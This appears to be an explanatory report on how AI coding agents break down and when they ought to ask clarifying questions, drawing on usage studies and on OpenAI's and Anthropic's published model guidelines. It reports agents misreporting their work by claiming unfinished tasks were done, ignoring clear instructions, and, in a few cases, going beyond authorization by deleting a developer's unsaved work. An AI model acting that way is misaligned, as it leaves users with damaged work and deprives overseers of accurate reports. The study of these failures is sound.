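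Across all sessions, including those in code editors, underspecified instructions accounted for 15% of breakdowns. In one case, a developer asked for pagination and got infinite scrolling instead of numbered pages. Agents failed to follow a clear instruction in 36% of breakdowns, and the cause was impossible to determine in another 27%. These shares are approximate, because the causes assigned by a model matched the researchers' final labels only 72% of the time.

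A longer instruction wouldn't have helped much when the agent ignored what the developer had already written. Developers can't rely on the agent's own report to reveal that it ignored an instruction, because 23% of breakdowns involved an agent misreporting its work, usually by claiming to have finished something it hadn't. The overall rate of breakdowns fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but the shares of breakdowns that involved broken rules and inaccurate reports grew.

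### What the user needs to know

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how users divided the work with Claude Code in about 400,000 sessions. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. For example, the manager would decide what the cash sheet has to include and leave the spreadsheet formulas to the agent.

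Claude rated each user's expertise in the task at hand, not in programming generally. An accountant who has never used Python but can state exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. Sessions with novices ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Each prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with about five for a novice.

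Anthropic concludes that people get better work from an agent when they understand the problem, and that working knowledge of it provides most of the benefit. This fits the experiment in which people wrote longer prompts for a better image generator, because they also had to specify the result they wanted.

However, the expertise ratings partly depend on how the session went, because Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A user whose session went badly for some other reason could therefore look like a novice. Anthropic compared sessions where the work was similar in kind and value, but this doesn't remove the problem.

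### What developers tell their models about asking

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The first version included "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among its defaults, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The blogger thezvi lists a later wording in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." The later version explicitly includes proceeding on a stated assumption as well as asking.

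In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells models to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask "as appropriate". Its example is an assistant that deletes all of a user's files when asked to clean up the desktop.

Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell and Carlsmith, tells Claude models to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and look for the most plausible meaning. Someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several, but someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Claude should also respect preferences that users wouldn't think to mention, such as keeping to the programming language they are already using.

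Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to ask clarifying questions when there is "genuine ambiguity", but they also consider it a fault to ask more than necessary on simple agent tasks. They don't treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe.

OpenAI's wording depends more on what the agent is about to do, and Anthropic's more on how clear the request is. The difference matters when an agent is nearly sure but a mistake would be serious. Suppose it is 95% sure which customer records the manager wants deleted, and deleting the wrong ones would add a loss of 1,000 units. The request is hardly ambiguous, but a question that removes the doubt prevents an average loss of 50 units, while asking it loses only 2. For Anthropic, Askell and Carlsmith cover such cases separately, telling Claude to consider how reversible a harm would be and to avoid actions that could do severe or irreversible harm even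 if a user asks for them.

Irreversible actions seem to be uncommon. Anthropic's autonomy study classified 0.8% of agents' actions through its public programming interface as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In Claude Code, each prompt leads to about ten actions. If the same 0.8% applied there, an agent that sought approval before every irreversible action would interrupt the user at most about once every 12 prompts. That is more often than Baumann and colleagues found Claude Code asking for clarification, but it may be acceptable if it prevents mistakes that can't be undone.

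Tang and colleagues found that only 11 of 16,118 breakdowns caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, the agent had gone beyond what the developer had authorized, for example by deleting work that the developer hadn't yet saved to the project's history. A rule about ambiguous requests wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the agent may have ignored a clear instruction.

Words such as "genuine" and "appropriate" leave the model to judge when to ask. The rules describe how the companies intend their models to behave, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave that way.

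### What the logs leave out

Logs seldom show what the user wanted, so a session looks successful if the manager accepts a wrong cash sheet without checking it. If the manager corrects the total by hand, the agent's log may not contain the correction. Anthropic's strictest measure of success requires passing tests, saved work or the user's explicit confirmation, but it doesn't show whether anyone later used the result.

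Failed sessions can also be missing entirely. Baumann and colleagues' collection includes a session only if the developer saved its log with the project, so abandoned work may never appear. The average session scored 73 out of 100 for success. The researchers calculate that if another 20% of sessions had been abandoned and scored zero, the average would be 59.

Users also change which tasks they give an agent. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and Anthropic estimates that the average task became about 27% more valuable. If an agent asks questions in 5% of turns on easy tasks and 15% on hard ones, its overall rate rises from 7% to 9% when hard tasks grow from 20% to 40% of turns. A company could mistake this rise for better judgment about when to ask, even though the agent hasn't changed.

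Anthropic has an interest in how its product looks, and it used its own model to classify the conversations. Outside researchers can't check Anthropic's private logs. The public logs come from developers who chose to share their work, and about 16% of Baumann and colleagues' sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool.

Neither kind of log shows what would have happened if the agent had asked instead of guessing, or the reverse. A company could find out by randomly varying how readily its agent asks questions, then comparing how much of the work users keep and how much time they spend answering.
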